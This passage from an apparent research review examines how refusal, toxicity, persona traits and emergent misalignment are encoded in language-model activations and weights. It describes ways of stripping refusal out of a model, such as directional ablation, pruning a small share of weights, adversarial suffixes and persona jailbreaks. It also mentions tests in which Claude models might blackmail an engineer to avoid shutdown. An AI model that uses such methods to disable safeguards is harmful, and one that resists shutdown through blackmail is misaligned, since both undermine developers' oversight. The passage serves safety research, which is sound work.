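In Llama and Qwen, the overlap with language was greatest in the late layers, where the features that predict harmful answers are also strongest. In Gemma, it was smallest there. Hindi had the highest score in any model, 0.57 in Qwen's late layers, while English had the lowest in Qwen.

The scores matched the results when Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the five harm features on Hindi prompts. All three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen, whose scores were above 0.5 at the layers used, also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi. Gemma, whose score was 0.04, continued to answer in Hindi. The share of fully fluent answers was 76% for Llama, 79% for Qwen and 95% for Gemma.

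Another test, on Vietnamese prompts, suggests that avoiding the overlap can make an intervention less effective. Using only safety features orthogonal to the language features kept the answers in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12.4% instead of 20.4%.

There are only a few of these interventions, and Gemma may differ because Upadhyaya and Sikdar used published autoencoders of a different design for it, while they trained their own for Llama and Qwen. The features also predict harmful answers, so they aren't the refusal direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite earlier work in which a refusal direction calculated from English prompts also worked in other languages. Refusal could therefore have a shared direction across languages even if some related features are tied to particular languages.

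### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model's chain of thought can also influence whether it refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They report that pushing activations away from refusal reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, and 70% when they deleted it. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under the same push, 94% of refusals reversed. Without any further push, the new text kept 48% of that effect.

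Part of the decision whether to refuse is stored in words the model has already written and reads back, and changing the activations afterwards doesn't erase those words. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the chain of thought can determine whether a model refuses, at least in models trained on another model's outputs.

A model's refusal signal can also change in the last few tokens before the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe to estimate how close a model was to refusing. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the estimate rose and stayed high during the chain of thought, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The drop happened at formatting tokens, where ordinary chat models also shift from representing harmfulness to representing refusal. A refusal direction calculated before these tokens may therefore be a poor measure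 of refusal at them, and vice versa.

### One dominant direction among several

The single-direction view explains why one well-chosen direction controls so many refusals, and why directions from quite different categories can all make a model refuse. But it doesn't explain why removing a direction for one category often leaves refusals in other categories intact, or why a model can recognise harm without refusing.

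Most of the evidence fits a combination of the two views, in which separate features detect different reasons to decline and feed into a dominant direction shortly before the answer. Pan and colleagues measured such links, and the features shared across the 11 categories are consistent with this account. It also explains why experiments have supported both views, because removing the dominant direction stops the model from refusing for nearly any reason, while removing a smaller direction affects only some refusals.

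Removing one of Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions ended refusals while hardly changing how strongly the activations expressed the dominant, difference-of-means direction. This is the main difficulty for the view that every reason to refuse acts through the dominant direction, because ending refusals by removing something else should then weaken that direction. Either there is a second route to refusal, or the two directions interact at tokens that the test didn't track. An experiment could decide between these by removing the independent directions while holding the dominant one at its normal strength at every token. If the refusals still ended, there would have to be a second route.

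The exact number of directions matters little to someone trying to remove refusal, because removing one direction found from varied prompts already eliminates most of it. The number matters more to a developer trying to protect refusal, since keeping the dominant direction intact may not be enough.

Extra dimensions don't necessarily make refusal harder to separate from capability, since five dimensions are still a tiny share of 4,096. The overlap with language in Llama and Qwen is far larger than expected by chance, and it affected the answers, so which directions safety uses probably matters more than how many there are.

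## Do safety-trained behaviours other than refusal have their own directions?

A model often settles whether to refuse within its first few words, and most refusals sound alike. Other behaviours that developers want, such as avoiding abusive language, admitting ignorance or keeping a steady character, have to continue throughout an answer. One direction might control these behaviours less cleanly than it controls refusal, and interfering with it might damage the text more.

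### Toxicity and the neurons that produce it

The most detailed evidence concerns toxic language and involves MLP neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The inner product of k with the residual stream determines how active the neuron is, and the neuron adds v, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. If v points towards swear words, the neuron makes them more likely whenever it is active.

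Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied neurons that promote toxic text in GPT-2 Medium, a small model. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then identified the neurons by looking for value vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model prefer harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons' weights barely changed. The neurons became less active because tiny changes throughout the model shifted the residual stream away from their key vectors.

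Suppose a toxic neuron has the key vector (1, 0) and the residual stream is (2, 3), so their inner product is 2. If training shifts the residual stream by (−1.8, 0), the inner product falls to 0.2 and the neuron almost switches off. Multiplying the key vector by ten brings the inner product back to 2. Lee and colleagues scaled up the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in this way, and toxicity returned to 0.458. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 23.3, and the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real continuations as much as before.

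By these measures, removing the behaviour caused no loss of capability, although DPO itself had raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3. In the linear null-space model, removing a behaviour reverses the change that training made, which would have undone that increase. Scaling the key vectors restores toxicity but leaves the training change in place. The test on Wikipedia text could also have missed side effects of making the toxic neurons more sensitive, because such text probably activates them very little.

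Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons explains the effect of DPO. In each pre-DPO model, they set chosen neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If those neurons explained the effect, the patched model should have become about as non-toxic as the DPO-trained one. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each patch reproduced.

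| Model | 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity | Four larger groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |

The early account therefore explains about a quarter of the effect in the model it came from, and far less in two of the others. The four groups are defined by whether a neuron points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Together they make up about half of all MLP neurons.

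The high percentages for these groups are less impressive than they look, because Yang and colleagues included only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during training. The contribution of most of the remaining neurons rose, which is probably why the patch could exceed 100%. The finding that DPO works through small changes in a very large number of neurons is more informative.

A change can involve many neurons and still lie along one direction. If 10,000 neurons each move the residual stream by 0.001 along the same direction, the total movement is 10. Subtracting the toxicity probe's direction at the last layer, without any training, produced between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. But when Yang and colleagues used three toxicity directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another. Like refusal, toxicity may therefore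 involve several directions.

The patching experiments also suggest that some of DPO's alignment tax is avoidable. In Llama, DPO typically more than halved the probability of the correct next token in ordinary text. Patching the four groups hardly changed this probability in any model, though overlap with real Wikipedia sentences fell by 5% to 12%.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as malice, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Like the usual refusal direction, a persona vector is a difference between mean activations, computed from system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. Researchers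 steer the model by adding or subtracting the vector.

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with six traits: the three above, plus humour, passion and helplessness. Steering controlled the traits, but at higher strengths the answers became incoherent, especially when it amplified a trait. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test declined only after coherence had declined.

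As with refusal ablation, multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of the damage. The coherence score is also imperfect because it penalises made-up facts, so some of the apparent damage from the hallucination vector is the hallucination itself.

The damage depends on where the model is steered. In each model, three attention heads in one layer contributed most to all six traits. Steering only those heads gave much better results than steering the whole residual stream. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score achievable with reasonably coherent text rose from 17.8 to 60.7 out of 100. The traits may be less concentrated in larger models, which had such heads in several layers.

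Izawa and colleagues also told Qwen to adopt a persona while they set the outputs of the most important heads to zero. Expression of the trait dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads had no such effect on the trait. This is good evidence that playing a character on request can be separated from knowledge. But when the researchers amplified harmful traits through the selected heads, MMLU scores and instruction following sometimes declined more than under ordinary steering, which suggests some overlap between harmful behaviour and capability.

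Steering vectors that point in quite different directions may have similar effects on sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector calculated from sycophantic answers with vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best role vectors had a low cosine similarity with the purpose-built vector, but they had 68% of its effect in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. Steering with the sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions, but this test is too small to show that honesty can change without affecting knowledge.

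### The direction in broadly misaligned models

Narrow training can change a model's character more broadly than intended. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in models trained on different harmful datasets, and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in others.

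Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads behind these directions. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Of the five heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction in each copy, three were the same in all of them. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's five heads with those of the original model:

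| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the selected heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall, and scores on 30 elementary maths questions changed by at most one question. This is weak evidence about capability, and the behavioural test used only nine prompts. All three copies started from the same model, so it is less surprising that they share heads than it would be for models with different origins.

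Work at OpenAI suggests that misalignment involves several directions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, and found ten features that strongly influence misalignment. The strongest, which they call a "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Other features concerned sarcasm, and different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas a satire feature did cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, which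 limits the damage to the text but doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Strengthening a single feature made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning under the same limit on incoherence. The strongest features in the other models made 16% to 35% of answers misaligned, and randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

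The features that induced misalignment most strongly were not the best ones to remove, though they should have been if one direction controlled it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest such feature did not reliably correct the models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

These features seem to come mostly from pretraining. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on incorrect advice and got similar results whether or not the model had received safety training. Safety training may therefore work more by keeping the model away from bad characters it already represents than by creating a separate direction for good character. It may also strengthen some useful features. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for refusal, safety guidance and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening one feature for the assistant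 role cut misaligned answers in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied that identity directly in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations in each role. The assistant axis is the average activation of the model's default assistant minus the average over the other roles. It closely matches the main way the roles differ from one another.

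Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else, and at high strengths Llama's and Gemma's responses became mystical and theatrical. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant along the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so the axis does not simply measure safety. The axis also partly predates safety training, since steering base models along it makes them more likely to write in the voices of helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

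To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation h only if its component along the axis v is below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, capping raises a component of 3 to 5 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

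This is the broadest capability test of any behaviour here except refusal. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on jailbreaks and capability tests, so the result for the best setting may slightly overstate how well capping works. Capping also doesn't change activations when the model is already in character, so its small effect on capability, like that of refusal ablation, is weak evidence that capability doesn't depend on the direction.

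### Steering, removal and their costs

| Behaviour | Type of test | Measured effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Steering and removal | Removal usually costs little on short tests, but more on hard reasoning |
| Low toxicity | Steering, and removal in GPT-2 Medium | Removal left perplexity and word overlap unchanged |
| Persona traits | Steering, and removal of attention heads | Strong steering destroyed coherence, while removal left it stable |
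| Sycophancy | Steering only | No new errors on 16 factual questions |
| Emergent misalignment | Steering, and replacement of attention heads | Replacement changed at most one of 30 maths answers |
| Assistant persona | Steering and capping only | Capping caused no loss on four benchmarks |

The null-space argument is about removing something that safety training added. Researchers did this in the tests on refusal and low toxicity. In the persona tests they removed the ability to play a character, and in the emergent misalignment tests they removed a fault that harmful training had introduced. Nobody in these studies deleted the assistant axis and then tested the model's capability. The evidence that a safety-trained behaviour other than refusal can be removed with little loss of capability therefore comes from one small model and two rough measures of text quality.

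Strong steering changes activations a lot, so incoherence under steering doesn't imply that removing the behaviour would harm capability. For behaviour that affects a whole answer, a convincing test would remove the behaviour and then check long answers for coherence and correctness.

### How far character training carries over

A direction calculated from one kind of prompt is useful only if the behaviour works the same way on other kinds. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this depends on how the model was trained. It tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which they might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on similar cases improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour on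 the test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma themselves. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories of well-behaved AI systems, also reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

Two models can score equally well on a safety test when one has learned a narrow habit and the other a broader behaviour. A direction calculated from the test's prompts might account for most of the narrow habit but only part of the broader behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it remains open whether the two kinds of training also produce different directions. Comparing the models' activations on the test and in the audits would be a good first step.

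Earlier training also affects what a model learns from safety fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens characters a model already represents. The same safety examples may therefore produce different behaviour, or different directions, in different models.

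## Does safety training change a separate part of the weights?

Most of the evidence so far concerns activations, but safety training acts by changing the weights. Two well-known results seem to disagree about whether it changes a separate part of them. One group found that removing a specific set of about 3% of a model's weights ends most refusals but leaves much of its capability. Another concluded that safety has no linear subspace of its own. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things.

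### Deleting the weights that refusals need

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scored the individual weights of two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each score is the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The paper averaged each weight's scores over harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately over ordinary instructions paired with answers.

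They then took the weights that ranked near the top for refusals and removed any that also ranked near the top for ordinary instructions. With a cut-off of 5% for both lists, this left 2.41% of the 7B model's weights, so about half of the weights most important for refusing were also among the most important for answering. Two unrelated lists would have shared only about one weight in twenty.

Setting the remaining weights to zero had these effects on the 7B model, which originally refused nearly all plain harmful requests and averaged 58% on six capability tests:

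| Weights set to zero | Plain harmful requests not refused | Not refused with an adversarial suffix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 58% |
| 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 51% |

An adversarial suffix is a string, often nonsense, that an attacker optimises to stop a model from refusing. Deleting less than 1% of the weights made the model vulnerable to such suffixes with no measurable loss of accuracy, but it still refused 94% of harmful requests that had no suffix. Ending nearly all refusals lowered accuracy by seven points.

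The drop in accuracy is larger than it looks because the six tests offer two or four options per question, so guessing would average about 37.5%. The original model scored about 20 points above guessing and the pruned model about 13, so pruning removed about a third of the margin. Directional ablation usually lowers scores less on short tests like these.

Wei and colleagues also worked with directions instead of individual weights. They collected each matrix's outputs while the model wrote refusals, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that held most of the output. They did the same for ordinary answers. If Πs projects onto the leading directions for refusals and Πu onto those for ordinary answers, the part they removed from a matrix W was

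ΔW = (I − Πu) Πs W

Suppose refusals use the direction (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary answers use (1, 0). An output of (3, 4) lies along the refusal direction, so Πs leaves it unchanged. I − Πu then removes the first coordinate, leaving (0, 4). Subtracting that from (3, 4) gives (3, 0), so the coordinate that ordinary answers use keeps its value.

In the 7B model, the study protected the 96 leading directions for ordinary answers and removed at most six directions per matrix. The model then failed to refuse 71% of plain requests, while its accuracy stayed at 58%. This is the study's best evidence for a separate safety component. The 13B model provided weaker evidence. With 1,670 directions protected, it failed to refuse 32% of requests and its accuracy was 62%. Reducing the number of protected directions to 720 raised the failure rate to 91% but lowered accuracy to 52%.

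When Wei and colleagues removed only the leading refusal direction from each matrix of the 7B model without this protection, accuracy fell to 38%, about the level of guessing. Deleting the weights that scored highest for refusals had a similar effect. The parts of the network that matter most for refusing are therefore not separate from capability. Only a small remainder can be separated, but removing it is enough to break refusal.

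### Where the remainder lies

*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) applies this approach to the same 7B model, as a stand-in for models that run on phones and other local devices. It addresses the risk that a hardware fault or an attacker might corrupt the stored weights. The paper scores each weight by its size and the size of the activations it multiplies, then tests different parts of the network separately. The intact model scored 52.2% on a small set of benchmarks.

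| Matrices affected | Share of all weights set to zero | Plain harmful requests not refused | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |
| MLP output | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| Attention output and MLP output | 0.23% | 58% | 51.3% |
| All MLP matrices | 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |

Over half the effect came from the MLP output matrices, which write the MLPs' results to the residual stream. Capability fell steadily as the model stopped refusing more requests, and the last five-point rise in compliance came with a 2.6-point drop in accuracy. As in the earlier study, a partial loss of refusal reduced capability only slightly, while a nearly complete loss reduced it substantially.

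Even 0.19% of this model is about 13 million weights, far more than an attacker could expect to change through a few hardware faults. Karamat and Chamon haven't yet compared their results with the effect of deleting the same number of random weights. Both studies count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so they don't show that the damaged models gave competent harmful help. Both tested only Llama-2 chat models, which date from 2023.

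Deleting these weights harms refusal, but freezing them during fine-tuning does little to protect it. Wei and colleagues froze the 48% of weights that scored highest for refusals, then fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 ordinary instructions. The model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, the same share as without freezing. Freezing 67% of the weights lowered this only to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original refusal mechanism.

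Other evidence suggests that safety updates are concentrated. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that the gradients from different refusal examples mostly lie in the same few directions, so one general example produces nearly the same update as a whole batch. But a concentrated update can still change directions that capability depends on, so this finding doesn't show that safety is separate from capability.

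### A model with a known safety update

Developers rarely release the version of a model from just before safety training, so outsiders usually can't calculate how safety training alone changed the weights. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by training a small transformer from scratch, with six layers and about three million parameters.

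Their task imitates requests such as "design a bicycle". A formal grammar generates a string of 15 to 25 symbols, which stands for the subject matter. Two more symbols stand for verbs, and each corresponds to a fixed rule for replacing every symbol in the string. The model has to write out the string after both replacements.

Whether a real request is unsafe depends on the combination of its verb and subject. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs isn't. To imitate this, Jain and colleagues divided the strings into two kinds. Eight of the ten verbs in the safety training data were safe with one kind of string, but only two were safe with the other.

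The model first learned the grammar and the replacement rules. Safety training then taught it to answer unsafe inputs with only a "null" symbol. Jain and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also penalises the unwanted answer. With the higher of two learning rates, the DPO-trained model was 98.6% accurate on safe inputs and 99.6% accurate on unsafe ones, so it had learned to refuse with little loss of capability.

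They then examined the first matrix of the MLP in each of the last two layers. Let W be this matrix before safety training, and ΔW the change that safety training made to it. Most of what ΔW adds to the output lies outside the range of W, so W could not produce it from any input. ΔW also affects unsafe inputs much more than safe ones, on which its effect is close to zero.

This example shows how these two properties work together. Suppose W turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂, 0), and safety training adds (0, 0, x₂) to the output. Suppose also that safe inputs have a second coordinate near zero. The safe input (3, 0) gives (3, 0, 0) both before and after training. The unsafe input (3, 2) gives (3, 2, 0) before training and (3, 2, 2) after. The nonzero third number is a new signal that later layers can use to trigger a refusal.

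Safety training also changed how activations vary between inputs. In the last layer of the DPO-trained model, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in activations on unsafe inputs, compared with 12% on safe inputs. This is partly expected because the model should give the same output for every unsafe input but many different outputs for safe ones. The result is therefore better evidence that refusals are uniform than that they are separate from capability.

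Jain and colleagues tested the effect of ΔW by adding different multiples of it to the original weights. This mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs. Supervised fine-tuning was the weakest of the three methods, and adding more than the full ΔW it produced made the model more resistant to jailbreaks while hardly changing its behaviour on safe inputs. The stronger methods didn't show this benefit.

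In the DPO-trained model, the narrow trigger that preserves capability also makes the safety behaviour easy to evade. One type of jailbreak mixed safe and unsafe subject matter in the same string. The model followed these instructions with 97.2% accuracy instead of writing the null symbol, and on successful attacks ΔW acted about as weakly as it did on safe inputs.

### Which null space did they measure?

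Jain and colleagues describe safety training as moving unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights. They measured the *left null space* of the first MLP matrix W, which contains the output directions at right angles to everything W can produce (the third axis in the example above). This differs from the ordinary null space of W, which contains the inputs that W maps to zero, and from the null space of a capability readout C, which is the one the null-space argument requires.

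A change in W's left null space can still affect capability. W turns 192 numbers into 768, and all 768 pass through a nonlinear step to the next matrix in the MLP. The new signal can cause a refusal only if it affects later layers. In the example, a later layer that added up the three numbers would get 7 instead of 5 for the input (3, 2).

ΔW preserves capability because it hardly acts on safe inputs. In the null-space argument, this resembles the case where r·h is close to zero rather than the case where Cr is zero, so capability might still suffer on inputs that activate the change.

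The left null space is also so large that almost any change would fall mostly inside it. The outputs of W fill at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 576. A random output direction would therefore have at least 75% of its squared length in the left null space on average, so its projection there would be about 0.87 times its full length. Jain and colleagues also trained a copy of the model further on ordinary instructions. That update had a much smaller component in the left null space, so in this small model safety training did create output directions that ordinary training didn't.

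Their evidence from larger models is weaker. They found a similar pattern in Llama-2 7B, but had to subtract the base model from the chat model, so the difference includes instruction tuning as well as safety training. They had no baseline from ordinary instruction tuning for Llama. The corresponding matrices turn 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so a random direction would again have most of its squared length, at least 63%, in the left null space.

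Comparing activations on safe and unsafe prompts is more informative, because instruction tuning should affect both alike. Jain and colleagues wrote short prompts of both kinds, such as "design a cycle" and "design a bomb". Between the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B, activations for unsafe prompts moved further outside their original subspace than activations for safe prompts did. In the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, activations for the two kinds of prompt also formed separate clusters, especially in later layers. These results support the idea that safety training acts selectively on unsafe inputs in real models, though such simple prompts could exaggerate the effect.

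### Does later training use the same directions?

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights by examining how further training changed five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. If safety had its own subspace, training on harmful data should mostly change the weights within it, and unrelated training should mostly avoid it.

For each model, the researchers subtracted the base weights from the released aligned weights to get the alignment update. They used singular value decomposition to rank the update's output directions by how much of its squared size, or energy, each held. They then trained one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. From the weight change in each training run, they kept only the part that lay along the highest-ranked alignment directions, and tested the resulting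 model.

For both types of training, the leading directions held no more of the new updates' energy than the same number of random directions, but they had more effect on behaviour. The table, which is calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores, shows how much of each training effect remained when they kept half the directions. The mathematics scores are accuracy on GSM8K. For harmfulness, another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The random directions were randomly selected from the same alignment update.

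| Model | Maths gain kept, leading directions | Maths gain kept, random directions | Harm increase kept, leading directions | Harm increase kept, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

Full mathematics training raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30, and keeping only the half of the update along leading directions raised it to 0.26. Full harmful training raised the model's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the leading half of that update raised the score to 2.61, while keeping a random half raised it to 2.09.

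Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful training alike, and so reflect general learning instead of safety, but the table only partly supports this. In four of the five models, using leading instead of random directions preserved more of the extra harm than of the extra mathematical skill. The advantage in mathematics was only one or two points of accuracy, about what chance could produce on a test of this size. The leading directions may therefore be partly specific to safety. The comparison can't settle this, because accuracy and a five-point harmfulness score may respond differently to half an update.

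Keeping fewer directions gives better evidence against a small safety subspace. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the leading 1% of alignment directions, 1% to 13% of the increase in harm remained, depending on the model. Harmful training therefore doesn't work mainly by reversing the few strongest changes that alignment made.

### Filtering harmful training out of an update

Their next experiment is closer to what a developer would want to do. They trained on data that was 20% harmful and 80% mathematics, then removed the part of the resulting update that lay along the alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, this should have reduced harmfulness more than mathematical skill. Ponkshe and colleagues report that harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced mathematical skill faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness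 fell at about the same rate either way.

The tables for this experiment don't match that description. According to their captions, the filter keeps the part of the update along the chosen directions, and the numbers fit this. At a setting of 1%, Llama 2 7B scores 0.21 on mathematics and 1.77 on harmfulness, almost the same as the aligned model before training. If the filter had removed only 1% of the directions, nearly all of the update would have remained, and the scores should have been close to the fully trained model's 0.30 and 3.08. The tables also give different accuracies for the leading directions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. At settings of 50%, 75% and 99%, the accuracies are 0.55, 0.57 and 0.58 in one table and 0.52, 0.55 and 0.56 in the other.

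The tabulated numbers therefore shouldn't be read as results of removing alignment directions. The claim that filtering fails is based on the paper's plots and its description of them. The claim may well be right, but the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether any other safety subspace might exist by comparing the updates with each other. For each update, they took enough leading output directions to hold a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthogonal unit vectors along those directions, and there are k₁ and k₂ of them, the overlap is

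overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator adds up the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, so orthogonal subspaces score 0 and identical ones score 1.

In three-dimensional space, the plane containing the first and second axes shares one axis with the plane containing the first and third, so the numerator is 1 and the overlap is 1/2. This is lower than the average overlap between two random planes in three dimensions, which is 2/3. A score means little without this random baseline, which is max(k₁, k₂)/d in a space of d dimensions.

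All pairs of updates overlapped more than the baseline. The alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair, at any layer of any of the five models. One might expect them to overlap most if safety had its own subspace, since one adds safety and the other removes it. In the results Ponkshe and colleagues highlight, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. They report these scores as curves, not in a table, so the order of the pairs is clearer than the size of the differences.

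Part of this could come from how the updates were made, since similar training conditions might produce similar updates regardless of the data. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much larger training run.

Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on safe answers only, to separate safety from other parts of alignment. Here the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most, which shared starting points can't easily explain. But this training made the models only slightly safer. Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the released chat model, so these updates are a poor place to look for a safety subspace. A later check with DPO on Llama 3.2 1B gave the same overall pattern.

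The last experiment applied the overlap score to activations, using mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. Activations for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. This rules out a simple picture in which harmful prompts occupy their own region. Researchers can still find directions that control refusal in a particular model, as Ponkshe and colleagues accept. They dispute only that such directions form a stable subspace that is unique to safety and survives further training.

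### One name for several subspaces

The studies differ first in how they define a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues use the largest changes made by alignment, which include everything alignment teaches. Wei and colleagues start with whatever matters for refusals and exclude the part that also matters for ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues' method is designed to find a separable safety component if one exists, while a method based on the largest changes could easily miss it.

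Methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning add further definitions. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses "safety-sensitive subspace" for the weight components that contribute most on harmful prompts, and freezes them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "safety subspace" for the input directions along which harmful prompts vary least. It chooses these directions because weight changes along them barely affect the model's response to those prompts. The two methods have the same aim but give similar names to nearly opposite parts of the network, so a result about one of these subspaces may not apply to another.

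A direction can also control behaviour while making up very little of an update. Suppose alignment changes a matrix by 10 units along one direction, which improves general instruction following, and by 1 unit along another, which controls refusal. The first direction holds 100/101 of the energy (the squared size of the change), or just over 99%. An analysis that keeps 99% of the energy will therefore drop the refusal direction, even though deleting that direction would end refusals.

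Keeping more of the energy still leaves the overlap score almost unable to detect a single shared direction. If two updates each have 500 leading directions, a refusal direction that they share perfectly adds at most 1/500, or 0.002, to their overlap. The random baseline in a space of 4,096 dimensions is already about 0.12. The score can therefore rule out only a safety subspace large enough to dominate the updates.

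*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) gives a practical example of the same problem in guard models, which classify content as harmful or harmless. It calculates a safety subspace by taking the difference between the average activations for the two classes and multiplying it by five, so that this direction dominates the leading singular values. The multiplication would be unnecessary if the safety direction always ranked first without it.

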